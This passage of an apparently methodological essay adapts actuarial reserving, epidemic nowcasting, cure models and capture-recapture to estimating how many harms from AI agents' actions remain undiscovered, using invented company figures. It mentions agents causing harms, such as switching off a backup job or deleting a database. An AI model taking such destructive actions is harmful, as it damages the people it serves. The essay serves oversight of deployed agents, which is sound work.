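The right answer is 148 more, because each cohort will eventually reach 80. The projection stops at 59 because no cohort is more than four months old. Getting from 59 to 80 means multiplying by about 1.36, which actuaries call a tail factor, and the triangle contains no information about it. *From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving* (2026) avoids the problem by assuming that at least one accident period has fully developed, but a company whose agent has been running for four months can't assume that.

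One way to estimate the tail is to extend the trend in the factors. *The Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* (Mack, 1999) describes fitting a straight line to the logarithm of f_k − 1, reading the factors for later ages off the line, and multiplying them together. For the invented company, this gives a tail factor of about 1.15 and a total of 68 harms, which is still 12 too few. The line falls too steeply because the later factors approach 1 more slowly than the first three suggest.

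Mack says that the final choice of tail factor is the actuary's personal assessment. In his example he picks 1.05, with an error of 0.02 in the factor itself and another 0.03 for random variation. The standard error for the oldest accident year is 0 without a tail factor, because the method treats that year as finished. Mack's choice raises it to 107,000, on a projected total of about 2 million.

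A company with an older agent could use the tail from that agent's cohorts, provided people discover harm from both agents equally quickly. Even a perfect tail factor would account for only the 80 of the 100 harms that are discoverable.

### How uncertain the projection is

Actuaries used the chain-ladder method as a recipe long before they had a good measure of its error. Mack (1993), in *Distribution-Free Calculation of the Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates*, identified three assumptions behind the recipe:

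- A cohort's expected count at the next age is its current count times f_k, whatever its earlier history.
- The cohorts are independent of each other.
- The variance of the next count is proportional to the current count.

From these he derived a standard error for a cohort's projected total Ĉ:

(standard error)² = Ĉ² × Σ (σ_k²/f_k²) × (1/Ĉ_k + 1/S_k)

The sum runs over the steps still to come. Ĉ_k is the cohort's own count at age k, known or projected, and S_k is the total count at that age in the cohorts used to calculate f_k. The factor σ_k² measures how much individual cohorts' growth varies around f_k. The 1/Ĉ_k term accounts for random variation in the cohort's future discoveries, and the 1/S_k term accounts for error in the estimate of f_k.

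In the table above every cohort grows identically, so this standard error would be zero. Real counts vary by chance, as in this second invented triangle:

| Cohort | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months | 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 25 | 38 | 52 | 60 |
| February | 19 | 37 | 47 | |
| March | 26 | 41 | | |
| April | 22 | | | |

The factors are now 1.66, 1.32 and 1.15. April's projected count at four months is 56, with a standard error of about 9.5. Over 80% of the squared error comes from the step from one month to two. Two standard errors either side of 56 give a range of 37 to 75. The eventual total of 80 lies outside this range because the range covers only harms discovered within four months.

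Estimates for the newest cohorts are usually the most uncertain. In one of Mack's examples, from mortgage insurance, the standard error was 26% of the estimated outstanding claims for all years together but 133% for the most recent year.

These figures leave out the possibility that the model is wrong. Mack (1997), in *Measuring the Variability of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates*, gives asbestos as an extreme example of claims that did not follow past experience. For agents, the equivalent might be a type of harm that nobody yet knows to look for.

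The proportional growth assumption is also doubtful for counts of harms. If people discover harms independently of each other, an unusually high count in the first month may be due to chance, which is no reason to expect more discoveries in the second. *Mack's estimator motivated by large exposure asymptotics in a compound Poisson setting* (2023) studies a model of this kind, in which claims arrive at random and vary in size. The model contradicts Mack's assumptions, but his error estimate still works if the insurer's portfolio is large enough. A company with about 23 discoveries in a cohort's first month may have too few for the estimate to work.

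### A month with no discoveries

If people have discovered no harm from the April cohort after a month, the chain-ladder method multiplies zero by the growth factors and projects zero. The standard error is then zero too, which Mack says "obviously makes no sense".

The Bornhuetter-Ferguson method starts from a prior estimate of the cohort's total and adds the part of it that should still be undiscovered:

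projected total = discovered so far + prior × (1 − 1/f)

Here f is the product of all the remaining factors, including the tail. For a one-month-old cohort f is 80/23, or about 3.5, so with a prior of 80 the method projects 80 × 0.71, or about 57 harms still to come. The method still needs a tail factor, because without one it would project 49.

In an example they invented, Bornhuetter and Ferguson expect losses of $7.6 million from the 1971 accident year, based on premiums. With f at 1.65, 39.4% of those losses, or $2.99 million, have yet to emerge. The chain-ladder method gives $2.76 million because the claims reported so far, $4.25 million, are a little lower than expected. Bornhuetter and Ferguson recommend using expected losses when data are thin, the line of business is new, or claims take a long time to develop. Harm from agents probably meets all three conditions.

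An agent's operator can get a prior by multiplying the number of actions by the rate of harm eventually discovered in older cohorts. This works well for a small deployment. If a team's agent is expected to cause two discoverable harms a month, there is a 57% chance that people will discover none in the first month, and the method still projects about 1.4 later discoveries.

The invented company, however, expects 23 discoveries, and the chance of seeing none is roughly one in ten billion if discoveries are independent. If it did see none, something must have changed. The right projection is 0 if the agent has stopped causing harm and 80 if nobody looked for harm in April. The method's projection of 57 is wrong in both cases, so the company should find out what happened before projecting anything.

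An unexpectedly high count causes a similar problem. If people discover 46 harms in the first month instead of 23, chain-ladder projects a total of 160 and Bornhuetter-Ferguson projects 103. Chain-ladder is right if the agent caused twice as many harms as expected. But if a new monitor simply found the usual harms sooner, the total is still 80. The 103 is a weighted average of 160 and the prior of 80, where the weight on 160 is the share of harms normally discovered in the first month.

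### Harms that develop at different speeds

Combining different kinds of harm in one triangle is safe only if their proportions stay the same. Bornhuetter and Ferguson warn about this using the example of personal and commercial car insurance, where commercial claims take longer to develop and commercial business may grow faster.

The agents at the invented company described earlier cause 50 obvious harms and 50 slow ones a month, with mean discovery delays of a week and a year. After one month people have found 53 of the 100, so multiplying the count by about 1.9 gives the eventual total. If the agents start doing more record-keeping and cause 100 slow harms a month, with the obvious ones unchanged, people will find 57 harms in the first month. Multiplying 57 by the old factor gives a projected total of about 108, but the true total is 150.

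Separate triangles would correct this on average, but the slow one would start from only eight discoveries. Chance could easily change that count by three, which would move the projected total by almost 40.

### Nowcasting in epidemics

Epidemiologists have a similar problem with recent cases that nobody has reported yet. They estimate the current number of cases from incomplete reports, which is called nowcasting. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) describes this as completing a "reporting triangle", with days instead of accident years. Nowcasting models usually add a smooth trend in the number of cases and give a range of plausible values.

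The mpox model uses data only from the last T days, where T is the longest delay it allows for. A short T lets the model adapt when reporting speeds up or slows down, but T must be long enough to include nearly all delays. If the invented company set T to four months, it would leave out 21 of every 80 discoverable harms.

New York City's health department used nowcasts in the spring of 2020, when the median delay from diagnosis to report was two days. *Nowcasting for Real-Time COVID-19 Tracking in New York City* later evaluated them for patients diagnosed from March to May. Nowcasts based on the last two weeks of data had smaller errors than those based on three weeks, and their 95% ranges contained the true count more often. The nowcasts also improved when they allowed for more variation than a Poisson distribution, which describes independent random events. Nowcasts of agent harms may need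 the same allowance, because one faulty instruction can cause dozens of harms at once. The two-week window is harder to apply to agent harms, because it is seven times the median delay in New York but much shorter than the invented company's median of about two months.

The earlier SARS estimate from Hong Kong, corrected for delays, was within one percentage point of the final death rate, though its confidence interval was wide.

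Recording the estimates before anyone knows the final counts makes the test stricter. *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* did this with eight methods run by independent teams. Every day from 22 November 2021 to 29 April 2022, the teams estimated hospitalisations for that day and the 28 days before it, and put the results in a public repository. The official figures could take weeks or months to settle. A company could likewise save each month's projection and compare it with later counts.

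The invented company would have to wait until a month's count was nearly complete before comparing its forecast with that count. The worked example in *Nowcast-It*, a software toolbox, treats the count eight weeks later as the truth, but according to the paper, the right wait depends on when the counts are complete. At the invented company, people discover only about 37 of a month's 80 discoverable harms within eight weeks, so a correct forecast of 80 would look like a serious overestimate at that point.

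### Estimating delays without a count of actions

Outsiders who compile lists of agent incidents don't know how many actions the agents took. Doctors had the same problem with AIDS patients infected through blood transfusions, because nobody knew how many recipients carried the virus without symptoms. Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola (1988), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Truncated Survival-Data, with Application to AIDS*, solved part of the problem by analyzing the delays in reverse time.

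Calculating the ordinary hazard of discovery requires knowing how many harms are still undiscovered. The reverse-time hazard is the chance that a harm was discovered at age j given that it was discovered by then, so it uses only known harms. As Seaman and colleagues set it out,

G_j = D_j / M_j

where D_j is the number of harms with a delay of exactly j. M_j is the number with a delay of j or less, counting only harms from actions old enough for a delay of j to have been observed. If τ is the longest delay the data could contain, the share of those harms discovered by age t is

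F(t)/F(τ) = (1 − G_{t+1}) × (1 − G_{t+2}) × … × (1 − G_τ).

In the first triangle, τ is four months. Only January is old enough to have harms discovered in the fourth month. It has 59 known harms, 8 of them discovered in that month, so G_4 = 8/59. January and February together had 102 known harms by the end of the third month, 24 of them discovered in that month, so G_3 = 24/102. The same calculation for the second month gives G_2 = 48/117. Subtracting each fraction from 1 and multiplying the results (51/59 × 78/102 × 69/117) gives 0.39, so people discovered 39% of the harms in the first month.

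The remainders are the reciprocals of the chain-ladder factors (for example, 51/59 is about 1/1.16). This holds for any triangle because both calculations compare the same cohorts' counts at neighbouring ages. Chain-ladder doesn't need a count of actions either, but Bornhuetter-Ferguson does if its prior comes from a harm rate.

The 39% is a share of harms discovered within four months. The share of all discoverable harms is about 28%, but the estimator can't recover that figure because F(τ) could be anything above 0 and up to 1. If someone knew from another source that people discover 74% of discoverable harms within four months, multiplying by 0.74 would correct the estimate. Fitting a standard curve, such as an exponential, also gives a value for F(τ), but Seaman and colleagues warn against trusting it just because the curve fits. The fit can be checked only up to τ, and curves with exactly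 the same shape up to that point can have very different tails.

Another problem is that G_4, which covers the longest delays, depends on the January cohort alone. Because G_4 appears in every product, an error in it carries over to every earlier age. If the oldest cohort has only a handful of known harms, Seaman and colleagues recommend choosing a smaller τ. This makes the estimate steadier, but it then covers an even shorter range of delays.

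### When a retrospective review finds many old harms at once

All these methods assume that the chance of discovering a harm depends on the age of the action and not on the calendar date. A retrospective review breaks this assumption. Suppose the invented company searches all its records at the end of April and finds about half the harms that people would otherwise have discovered later: 11 from January, 15 from February, 21 from March and 29 from April. The review adds these to the last known counts in each row, which lie along a diagonal of the triangle. Projections are again in italics.

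| Cohort | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months | 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 23 | 39 | 51 | 70 |
| February | 23 | 39 | 66 | *91* |
| March | 23 | 60 | *90* | *124* |
| April | 52 | *104* | *156* | *214* |

The factors jump to 2.00, 1.50 and 1.37. Chain-ladder now projects that 214 harms from April's actions will be discovered within four months, although only 80 will ever be discovered. Across the four cohorts, it projects about 250 more discoveries, while the true number is 72. The review inflated both April's count and the factors that multiply it, so the method projects as if every future month would include another search on the same scale.

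Mack's standard error for April rises to about 68, which gives some warning, but the true total is still almost two standard errors below the projection. The reverse-time estimator goes wrong in the same way. Its estimate of the share discovered in the first month is now 24% instead of 39%, so discovery seems slower just after the company sped it up.

The error can later reverse. In May, people will discover about 20 harms from these four cohorts instead of the 42 they would have found without the review, because the review has already found many of them. Someone who didn't know about the review might conclude that the agent had become safer.

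The public incidents from 2026 would distort a triangle in the same way, because their longest delays mostly reflect when companies searched their records.

Mack tests for such calendar effects by labeling each cohort's growth factor as larger or smaller than the median for its age, then checking whether a diagonal has mostly one label. If a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 10% of the time, he suggests halving the weight of the unusual factors. Even if a review raised every factor on the latest diagonal, the company would need at least seven monthly cohorts for the test to detect it.

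The company knows when it ran the review, so it doesn't need a test to find the date. It can record the discovery channel for every harm and leave the review's finds out of the triangle when calculating the factors. For April, this gives 23 discoveries through the ordinary channels and a projected 57 more, if the company has the right tail factor. The review has already found 29 of those 57, which leaves 28 still to be discovered.

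That subtraction is correct only if people would eventually have discovered those 29 harms without the review. If they were all among the 20 per month that nobody would otherwise find, or came from some other group of hidden harms, all 57 would still be to come. The company can't tell which is the case from the discovery dates alone. For later months, it should also treat discovery by a review as a competing event for discovery through the ordinary channels.

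## Estimating the share of actions that will ever prove harmful

The company doesn't know how many of a month's actions will ever prove harmful, and a tail factor and a prior total are both substitutes for that number. Cancer statisticians use a mixture cure model to estimate the share of patients who are cured and the timing of relapses together.

### The mixture cure model

In the model as applied to agents, someone will eventually discover harm from a share p of executed actions, and nobody will ever discover harm from the remaining 1 − p. Within the first group, discovery delays have density f(t), and S(t) is the share still undiscovered at age t, as before. Medical papers often use p for the cured share instead, as Silva-Resende and colleagues do.

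The likelihood measures how well given values of p and S fit the company's records. Each action contributes one of two terms to it:

- If someone discovered harm after a delay d, the action belongs to the first group and its delay was d. The term is p·f(d).
- If an action of age a has no known harm, it either belongs to the second group, with probability 1 − p, or belongs to the first and is still undiscovered, with probability p·S(a). The term is 1 − p + p·S(a).

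The best estimates are the values that maximize the product of all these terms. Dividing p·S(a) by the second term gives the chance that an action with no known harm will still turn out to be harmful. At the invented company, that chance is about 57 in 100,000 for a month-old action and 1.5 in 100,000 for a year-old one.

In this model, p is the rate of eventually discovered harm, not the residual harm rate. The likelihood treats the 20 harmful actions that nobody will find like harmless ones, so estimating how many harmful actions go undiscovered requires a different method that compares separate searches.

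### The same model in online advertising

Advertisers want to know what share of clicks leads to a purchase, but a purchase can come weeks after the click. Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) deals with this by predicting both whether a purchase will follow and how long it will take. If a click is older than its predicted delay and no purchase has followed, the model counts it as a failure. If it is too early to tell, the model gives the click little weight.

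*Display advertising* (Safari, Altman and Loughin, 2017) gives the model's two likelihood terms. With exponential delays at rate λ, they are p·λe^(−λd) and 1 − p + p·e^(−λa), the same as for agents. Both p and λ can vary with user and website characteristics. For agents, they could vary with the tool used or the size of a payment, although a company with 23 known harms could estimate very few such effects.

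Maximising this likelihood is slow, so Safari and colleagues start from a quick estimate that treats every click without a purchase as final. That estimate is too low, and they correct it using the delay distribution. If every action has the same p, their correction becomes

p = known harms / sum of F(age) over all actions.

For the three cohorts that are one, two and three months old, the company knows of 113 harms. The sum is 100,000 × (0.28 + 0.49 + 0.63), or 140,000, so the estimate of p is 0.081%. This is almost exactly right, but only because the calculation used the correct F.

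A company that doesn't know F can estimate it together with p. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018) does this by alternating between two steps. The first uses the current estimates to calculate the chance that each click with no purchase yet will lead to one later. The second re-estimates p and the delays, treating those chances as data. For example, suppose the invented company starts with a guess of 23 harms per 100,000 and the correct delay curve. Since 72% of discoverable harms are still hidden after a month, the first step adds about 16 expected discoveries, and the second raises the estimate to 39. Further rounds bring it to about 80.

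The evidence from advertising is mixed. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for the Entire Space Conversion Rate Prediction* (2020) compares several methods on one public and one commercial dataset. Partly correcting the clicks wrongly labelled as failures improved a relative measure of prediction quality by 2.3% and 2.6%, and Chapelle's model improved it more. But Yasui and Kato (2020), in *Learning Classifiers under Delayed Feedback with a Time Window Assumption*, chose not to model the delay, saying that such models perform poorly in practice and are difficult to choose between. They assume instead that a click's outcome is final after a certain time.

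That assumption is easier to defend in advertising. Safari and colleagues used public data from the advertising company Criteo, which cover two months of clicks and count only purchases made within 30 days of a click, so researchers soon know the final outcomes. Purchases are also recorded automatically. Harm from agents has no such time limit, and somebody has to notice it before it can be recorded.

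After fitting the model, advertisers keep its prediction of purchases and discard the delay curve, according to *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019). A company that wants to know how much harm people have yet to discover needs to keep the curve.

### Few harms found quickly, or many found slowly

When all the actions are young, the model can't reliably separate p from the speed of discovery. Take a single cohort of N actions, all of age a, with n known harms. Since 1 − p + p·S(a) equals 1 − p·F(a), the likelihood can be rearranged as

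[p·F(a)]^n × [1 − p·F(a)]^(N−n) × product of f(dᵢ)/F(a).

Here p appears only in the product p·F(a), which the number of known harms determines. The last factor depends only on how the known delays are spread between 0 and a. Two delay curves with the same shape up to age a therefore fit equally well, even if they differ later, because p can be adjusted to keep p·F(a) the same.

For example, the table shows how many harms people would discover by each age in the two cases compared earlier, one with 80 discoverable harms and a mean delay of 3 months, the other with 160 and a mean delay of 6.5 months.

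| Age | 80 harms, mean delay 3 months | 160 harms, mean delay 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 23 | 23 |
| 3 months | 51 | 59 |
| 6 months | 69 | 96 |
| 12 months | 79 | 135 |
| Eventually | 80 | 160 |

If the company knows that delays are exponentially distributed, the dates within the first month help a little to distinguish the two cases. The average delay among the harms found that month is 14.4 days in the first case and 14.8 in the second. But with only 23 harms, the average has a standard error of 1.8 days. The company would need about 1,500 known harms, from 6.5 million actions, for the difference to reach two standard errors.

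The counts become informative sooner. At three months they differ by 8, which could easily be chance, since a count of about 50 typically varies by 7. At six months they differ by 27, which is unlikely to be chance if people discover the harms independently.

### The choice of tail

The exponential curve is an assumption. Suppose the invented company has followed one cohort for three months and knows of 23 harms after the first month, 39 after the second and 51 after the third. It could also fit a Weibull curve, whose hazard falls with age if its shape parameter is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Or it could fit a log-normal curve, which assumes that the logarithms of the delays follow a bell curve. The log-normal hazard rises at first and then falls, which leaves a long tail.

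The table shows four curves that agree with the exponential one at one month and three months.

| Delay curve | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months | 12 months | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, shape 1.2 | 23 | 40 | 51 | 62 | 62 |
| Exponential | 23 | 39 | 51 | 79 | 80 |
| Log-normal | 23 | 39 | 51 | 94 | 143 |
| Weibull, shape 0.8 | 23 | 38 | 51 | 119 | 213 |

The early counts differ by at most two harms, far less than they would vary by chance, but the totals range from 62 to 213. At six months, the exponential and log-normal curves still differ by only about four harms, although one total is nearly twice the other.

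For agents, the exponential total is more likely to be too low than too high. If some harms are easy to discover and others hard, as seems to be true of Mandiant's breaches, the overall hazard falls with age. The hazard would rise in some cases, for example at a company that checks its records thoroughly only at the end of the year.

Advertising data are much more plentiful, but they don't support a single delay curve either. Yoshikawa and Imai point out that delays before purchases are often not exponential and have periodic patterns, and their flexible curve predicted purchases better than an exponential one. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) describes delays as long-tailed, different for each advertiser and liable to change over time. A flexible curve helps only with delays up to the age of the company's oldest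 action.

### When the harm begins after the action

Shikuri and Fujisawa split the delay into two parts and model each separately. If S₁ and f₁ describe the time until the harm begins, and S₂ the time from then until someone reports it, the chance of no report by age a is

S₁(a) + ∫ f₁(t)·S₂(a − t) dt, with the integral running from 0 to a.

The first part covers cases where no harm has happened yet, and the second covers cases where harm has happened but nobody has reported it. A report also shows when the harm began. For the agent that switched off a backup job in March, the harm would begin when a disk failed, and the report would include that date if the company could determine it.

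Shikuri and Fujisawa tested the model on simulated data and on records of 929 patients with colon cancer and 2,982 patients in the Rotterdam dataset. They treated each recurrence as known only once the patient had died. In one test they took the youngest quarter of patients as the new group, cut their follow-up short, and borrowed the timing of recurrences and reports from the older patients. The comparison methods left out the reporting delay, the borrowing, or both. The table gives the prediction error at the shortest follow-up, averaged over 100 trials.

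| Method | Simulated data | Rotterdam | Colon cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores reporting delay, no borrowing | 0.407 | 0.370 | 0.300 |
| Ignores reporting delay, borrows | 0.221 | 0.404 | 0.323 |
| Models reporting delay, no borrowing | 0.342 | 0.334 | 0.299 |
| Models reporting delay, borrows | 0.179 | 0.311 | 0.280 |

Borrowing and accounting for the reporting delay together gave the best result each time. Borrowing while ignoring the delay helped a lot in the simulation but made predictions worse for both sets of patients. The simulated data came from the same kind of model that Shikuri and Fujisawa fitted, so the patient records are the fairer test. The gains were smaller on those records, and in the colon data they were no bigger than about one standard deviation between trials. With four times the follow-up, all four methods did about equally well on the colon data.

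The model assumes that harm always occurs eventually, so it can't be applied to agents' actions as it stands. A company could replace S(a) in the cure model's second term with the formula above. It would then have to estimate two delay curves as well as p, and would have even less chance of separating them using data on recent actions.

### Tests for sufficient follow-up

Statisticians have tried to test whether a study has lasted long enough to estimate the cured share. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes* (2023) gives the usual definition, under which follow-up is sufficient if the longest possible follow-up time exceeds the longest possible delay. If delays are exponentially distributed, they have no maximum, so no follow-up meets this definition.

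The best-known test, which Maller and Zhou published in 1994, uses the gap between the last discovery and the end of follow-up. The analyst measures an equal period back from the last discovery and counts the discoveries in it, including the last one, to get M. If (1 − M/N)^N is below 0.05, where N is the number of actions, the analyst concludes that follow-up was sufficient. The idea is that a long gap after frequent discoveries suggests that few are left.

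With thousands of actions, the test is much too easy to pass, because it requires only three discoveries in that stretch. Suppose the invented company applies it to a cohort after one month, when people are still discovering harms at a fairly steady rate. The stretch will contain at least three discoveries by chance about one time in four. The company would then conclude that it had waited long enough, although 57 of the 80 discoverable harms were still hidden.

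Simulations in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes* found a similar problem with a version that Maller and Zhou published in 1996, which wrongly declared follow-up sufficient far more often than its stated error rate. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* cites another objection, by Klebanov and Yakovlev, that the 1994 test's result doesn't move steadily in one direction as follow-up gets longer, so more data can turn a pass into a failure.

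A newer test starts from the opposite assumption, that follow-up is sufficient, and looks for evidence against it. It compares the level where the Kaplan-Meier curve ends with a level extrapolated from the curve's tail. If a company has few known harms, the test will rarely find such evidence even when follow-up is too short, so passing it would be little reason to think follow-up is sufficient.

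*Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates* (Yuen, Musta and Van Keilegom, 2025) uses a looser standard, under which follow-up is sufficient in practice if an event is very unlikely after the study ends. A company would have to apply this standard to discoverable harms rather than to all actions, because harms still to be discovered can be a tiny share of actions but a large share of discoverable harms. After one month, they are 57 in 100,000 of the invented company's actions and 72% of its discoverable harms.

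Yuen and colleagues also allow for groups with different delays, such as different kinds of harm. They found that requiring each group to pass the test separately is too strict, because the test then rarely detects sufficient follow-up. Their method assumes that events do not become more frequent in the tail. An annual audit that finds a batch of year-old harms would break this assumption.

A company can use a fitted curve to work out how much longer to wait, which it couldn't do with even a reliable test. The prostate cancer estimate by Silva-Resende and colleagues is an example. But the result depends heavily on the curve's tail. For the three months of counts above, the exponential curve reaches 99% of its total after 14 months and the log-normal curve after about 29 years.

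### Using older agents, bounds and longer follow-up

A company that borrows its delay curve from an older agent can allow for error in that curve by using a prior distribution, which describes what the company believes about the delays before seeing the new data. Suppose older agents suggest a mean delay of 3 months, and the company is 95% sure that the new agent's mean is between 2 and 4.5 months. If 23 harms are known after one month and delays are exponential, the estimated total is about 81, with a 95% range of roughly 48 to 138, compared with roughly 50 to 120 when the delay is known.

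The extra uncertainty is modest because the prior is narrow. If the new agent's mean delay were 6.5 months, the true total would be 160, which is outside the range, and the first month's data would contain almost no sign of the error. A company should therefore publish the prior with the estimate and show how the result changes under a more pessimistic prior.

Bounds need fewer assumptions. After three months the company knows of 51 harms per 100,000 actions, so the eventual total for that cohort can't be lower. It found about 12 of them in the third month. If monthly discoveries don't increase after that, it will find at most 108 more in the next nine months, so the count at one year will be between 51 and 159. All four curves in the tail comparison fall within these limits. Chance variation would widen the limits, and a retrospective review could break the assumption by raising monthly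 discoveries.

A range this wide can still be enough to make a decision. If the company would withdraw the agent at 40 harms per 100,000 actions, it would withdraw it now. If its limit were 200 within a year, it could keep the agent running for now, though harms discovered after the first year might still exceed the limit. If its limit were 100, it would need more data to decide.

Those data have to come from following some actions for longer, and harm is so rare that a small sample won't help much. If the exponential curve is right, a random sample of 10,000 actions would contain about eight discoverable harms, and people would discover about three of them between the third month and the twelfth. The Weibull curve with the falling hazard predicts seven discoveries in that period, and the log-normal curve about four.

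Following whole cohorts works better. After a year, a full cohort of 100,000 would show about 79 harms under the exponential curve and 119 under that Weibull curve, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The log-normal curve gives about 94, so distinguishing it from the exponential curve would take about three such cohorts. If the log-normal curve is right, about a third of each cohort's discoverable harms would still be undiscovered.

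## Estimating undiscovered harms by comparing separate searches

Besides following a cohort for longer, investigators can estimate how many discoverable harms it contains by searching the same actions twice and comparing the results. Probably few harms remain undiscovered if the second search mostly finds ones the first already found, and probably many do if the two searches find mostly different harms.

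Ecologists use this reasoning, which they call capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later catch a second batch. The share of the second batch that is marked estimates the share of the whole population that they marked. Lists can replace marks. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains that if every record identifies its case, merging the lists shows which cases are on more than one.

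### The Lincoln-Petersen estimate

Suppose the invented company reviews the logs of one monthly cohort and separately collects customers' complaints about the same actions. It finds 40 harms in the logs and 30 in the complaints. Fifteen are on both lists, so the company knows of 55 different harms.

The log review found 15 of the 30 harms that customers complained about, which is half. If it also found half of the harms that nobody complained about, then its 40 finds are half of the total, and the total is 80. In general,

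N = n₁ × n₂ / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of harms on the two lists and m is the number on both. This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, named after two biologists. Subtracting the 55 known harms leaves 25 that neither search found. The table shows the estimated numbers in italics.

| | Complaint | No complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the log review | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Not in the log review | 15 | *25* | *40* |
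| Total | 30 | *50* | *80* |

An overlap of 15 could easily have been a little larger or smaller by chance, and the formula tends to be biased when the counts are small. Chapman's version corrects for this:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1 = 41 × 31/16 − 1 = 78.

The estimate's standard error is about 10, so the usual 95% interval runs from 58 to 99. But chance can raise the estimate more than it can lower it. If five fewer harms had appeared on both lists, Chapman's formula would have given about 115, and if five more had, about 60. An interval that allows for this runs from 65 to 109. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer intervals to single figures because intervals carry more information. However, the interval from 65 to 109 allows only for chance, and the method also depends on several assumptions.

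### Fixed numbers and correct matching

Both searches have to cover the same harms. Fixing the cohort keeps new actions out, but harm from an old action can still begin between the searches. For example, a disk may fail months after an agent switched off the backup. In that case, the estimate applies to the harms that exist by the second search, provided the new harms are as likely to cause complaints as the earlier ones.

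Repairs can inflate the estimate. If the company promptly fixes the harms that the log review finds, some customers will never notice them and won't complain. Suppose repairs prevent complaints about 3 of the 15 harms that both searches would have found. Customers then report 27 harms instead of 30, including 12 that the log review also found, and the estimate rises from 80 to 90.

Someone also has to decide which records describe the same harm. This can be hard because a log entry has an action number, but a customer may only write that an invoice looks wrong. If the company fails to match 3 of the 15 pairs, the estimate rises to 100. If it wrongly matches 3 pairs of unrelated records, the estimate falls to 67. Adding six groundless complaints to the second list would raise the estimate to 96.

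Researchers sometimes have to guess how many cases appear on both lists. In *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*, 95 of the 1,086 deaths on a media-based list had no match in the official death index. The researchers assumed that officials had classified these deaths correctly at the same rate as the matched ones, and so counted 43 of the 95 as on both lists.

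### Easy and hard harms

The basic formula assumes that, within each search, every harm is equally likely to be found. Another invented company, described earlier, caused 50 obvious harms and 50 slow ones. Suppose its log review finds 80% of the obvious harms and 20% of the slow ones, while complaints reveal 60% and 20%. The two searches find 50 and 40 harms, with 26 on both lists, so the estimate is about 77 instead of 100. The estimate is too low because both searches mostly find obvious harms, which makes the lists overlap more than they would if every harm were equally likely to be found.

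Estimating each kind of harm separately solves the problem in this example. The formula gives 40 × 30/24 = 50 obvious harms and 10 × 10/2 = 50 slow ones. But the second estimate depends on only two harms that both searches found. One more would lower it to 33, and one fewer would raise it to 100. The company also has to know which differences matter before it can sort the harms. A random audit avoids the problem if it is equally likely to find every harm, because only one of the two searches needs to meet that condition.

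### Searches that influence each other

The two searches also have to be independent. The odds ratio measures how far they depart from this:

odds ratio = (harms on both lists × harms on neither) / (harms on the first only × harms on the second only).

The ratio is 1 if the searches are independent. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) derives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate by setting the ratio to 1 and solving for the number on neither list. For the company's harms, this gives 25 × 15/15 = 25. If the ratio is 3, the company's records would look the same, but there are 75 unseen harms and 130 in total. The log review would then have found half of the harms that led to complaints but only a quarter of the rest.

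When a complaint leads staff to check the log, the same harm ends up on both lists. Suppose staff do this for the 15 harms known only from complaints and find 10 of them in the log. The log list grows to 50 and the overlap to 25, so the estimate drops to 60. The company still knows of 55 harms, but now appears to have missed only 5.

Disease registers often have this problem. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* warns that the hospital doctors who record a diagnosis are often the same people who report it elsewhere. Severity can have a similar effect because serious cases are more likely to be reported to every register, according to *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey*. If an agent deleted a database, for example, there would probably be both a complaint and an internal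 investigation.

The estimate is too high if the searches mostly cover different systems. Suppose 40 of the company's 80 harms are in its accounting system and 40 in its customer website. The log review finds 80% of the accounting harms and 20% of the website ones, while complaints reveal 25% and 50%. The lists still have 40 and 30 harms, but only 12 are on both, so the estimate is 100. The Izmir researchers had a similar gap, because they lacked three and a half months of laboratory data from one hospital that was still reporting cases. If the company's searches covered entirely separate systems, no harm would be on both lists. Lincoln-Petersen would then require dividing by zero, and Chapman's formula would give 1,270 harms.

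Anthropic's first search for break-ins found three incidents, and its second found the same three and a fourth, so the formula gives 3 × 4/3 = 4, with none left to find. This complete overlap is weak evidence that nothing was missed, because Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it began the second search, and both searches relied on AI models that may have overlooked the same break-ins.

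### Three or more lists

A third list can help measure the dependence between the first two. Suppose the first two lists are the same as before, the odds ratio is 3, and the true total is 130. The company also runs an automated scan of its databases, which finds 40% of the harms whether or not the other searches found them.

| | In the scan | Not in the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Log review and complaint | 6 | 9 |
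| Log review, no complaint | 10 | 15 |
| Complaint, not in the log review | 6 | 9 |
| Neither | 30 | *45* |

The company knows all four counts for the 52 harms in the scan, so it can calculate their odds ratio, which is (6 × 30)/(10 × 6) = 3. If the same ratio holds for the harms that the scan missed, 3 × 15 × 9/9 = 45 harms are on no list. Adding the 85 known harms gives a total of 130. *Capture–Recapture Method for Estimating Annual Incidence of Imported Dengue, France, 2007–2010* used odds ratios to check how much three surveillance systems depended on each other.

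Log-linear models generalise this calculation. They express the logarithm of each expected count as a sum, with one term for each list and an extra term for each pair of lists that may be dependent. Three lists produce seven known counts, which are just enough to estimate a constant, three list terms and three pair terms. The analyst therefore can't check whether the dependence between two lists is the same for harms on the third list as for harms missing from it, and has to assume that it is. A fourth list would allow that check but would require another untestable assumption.

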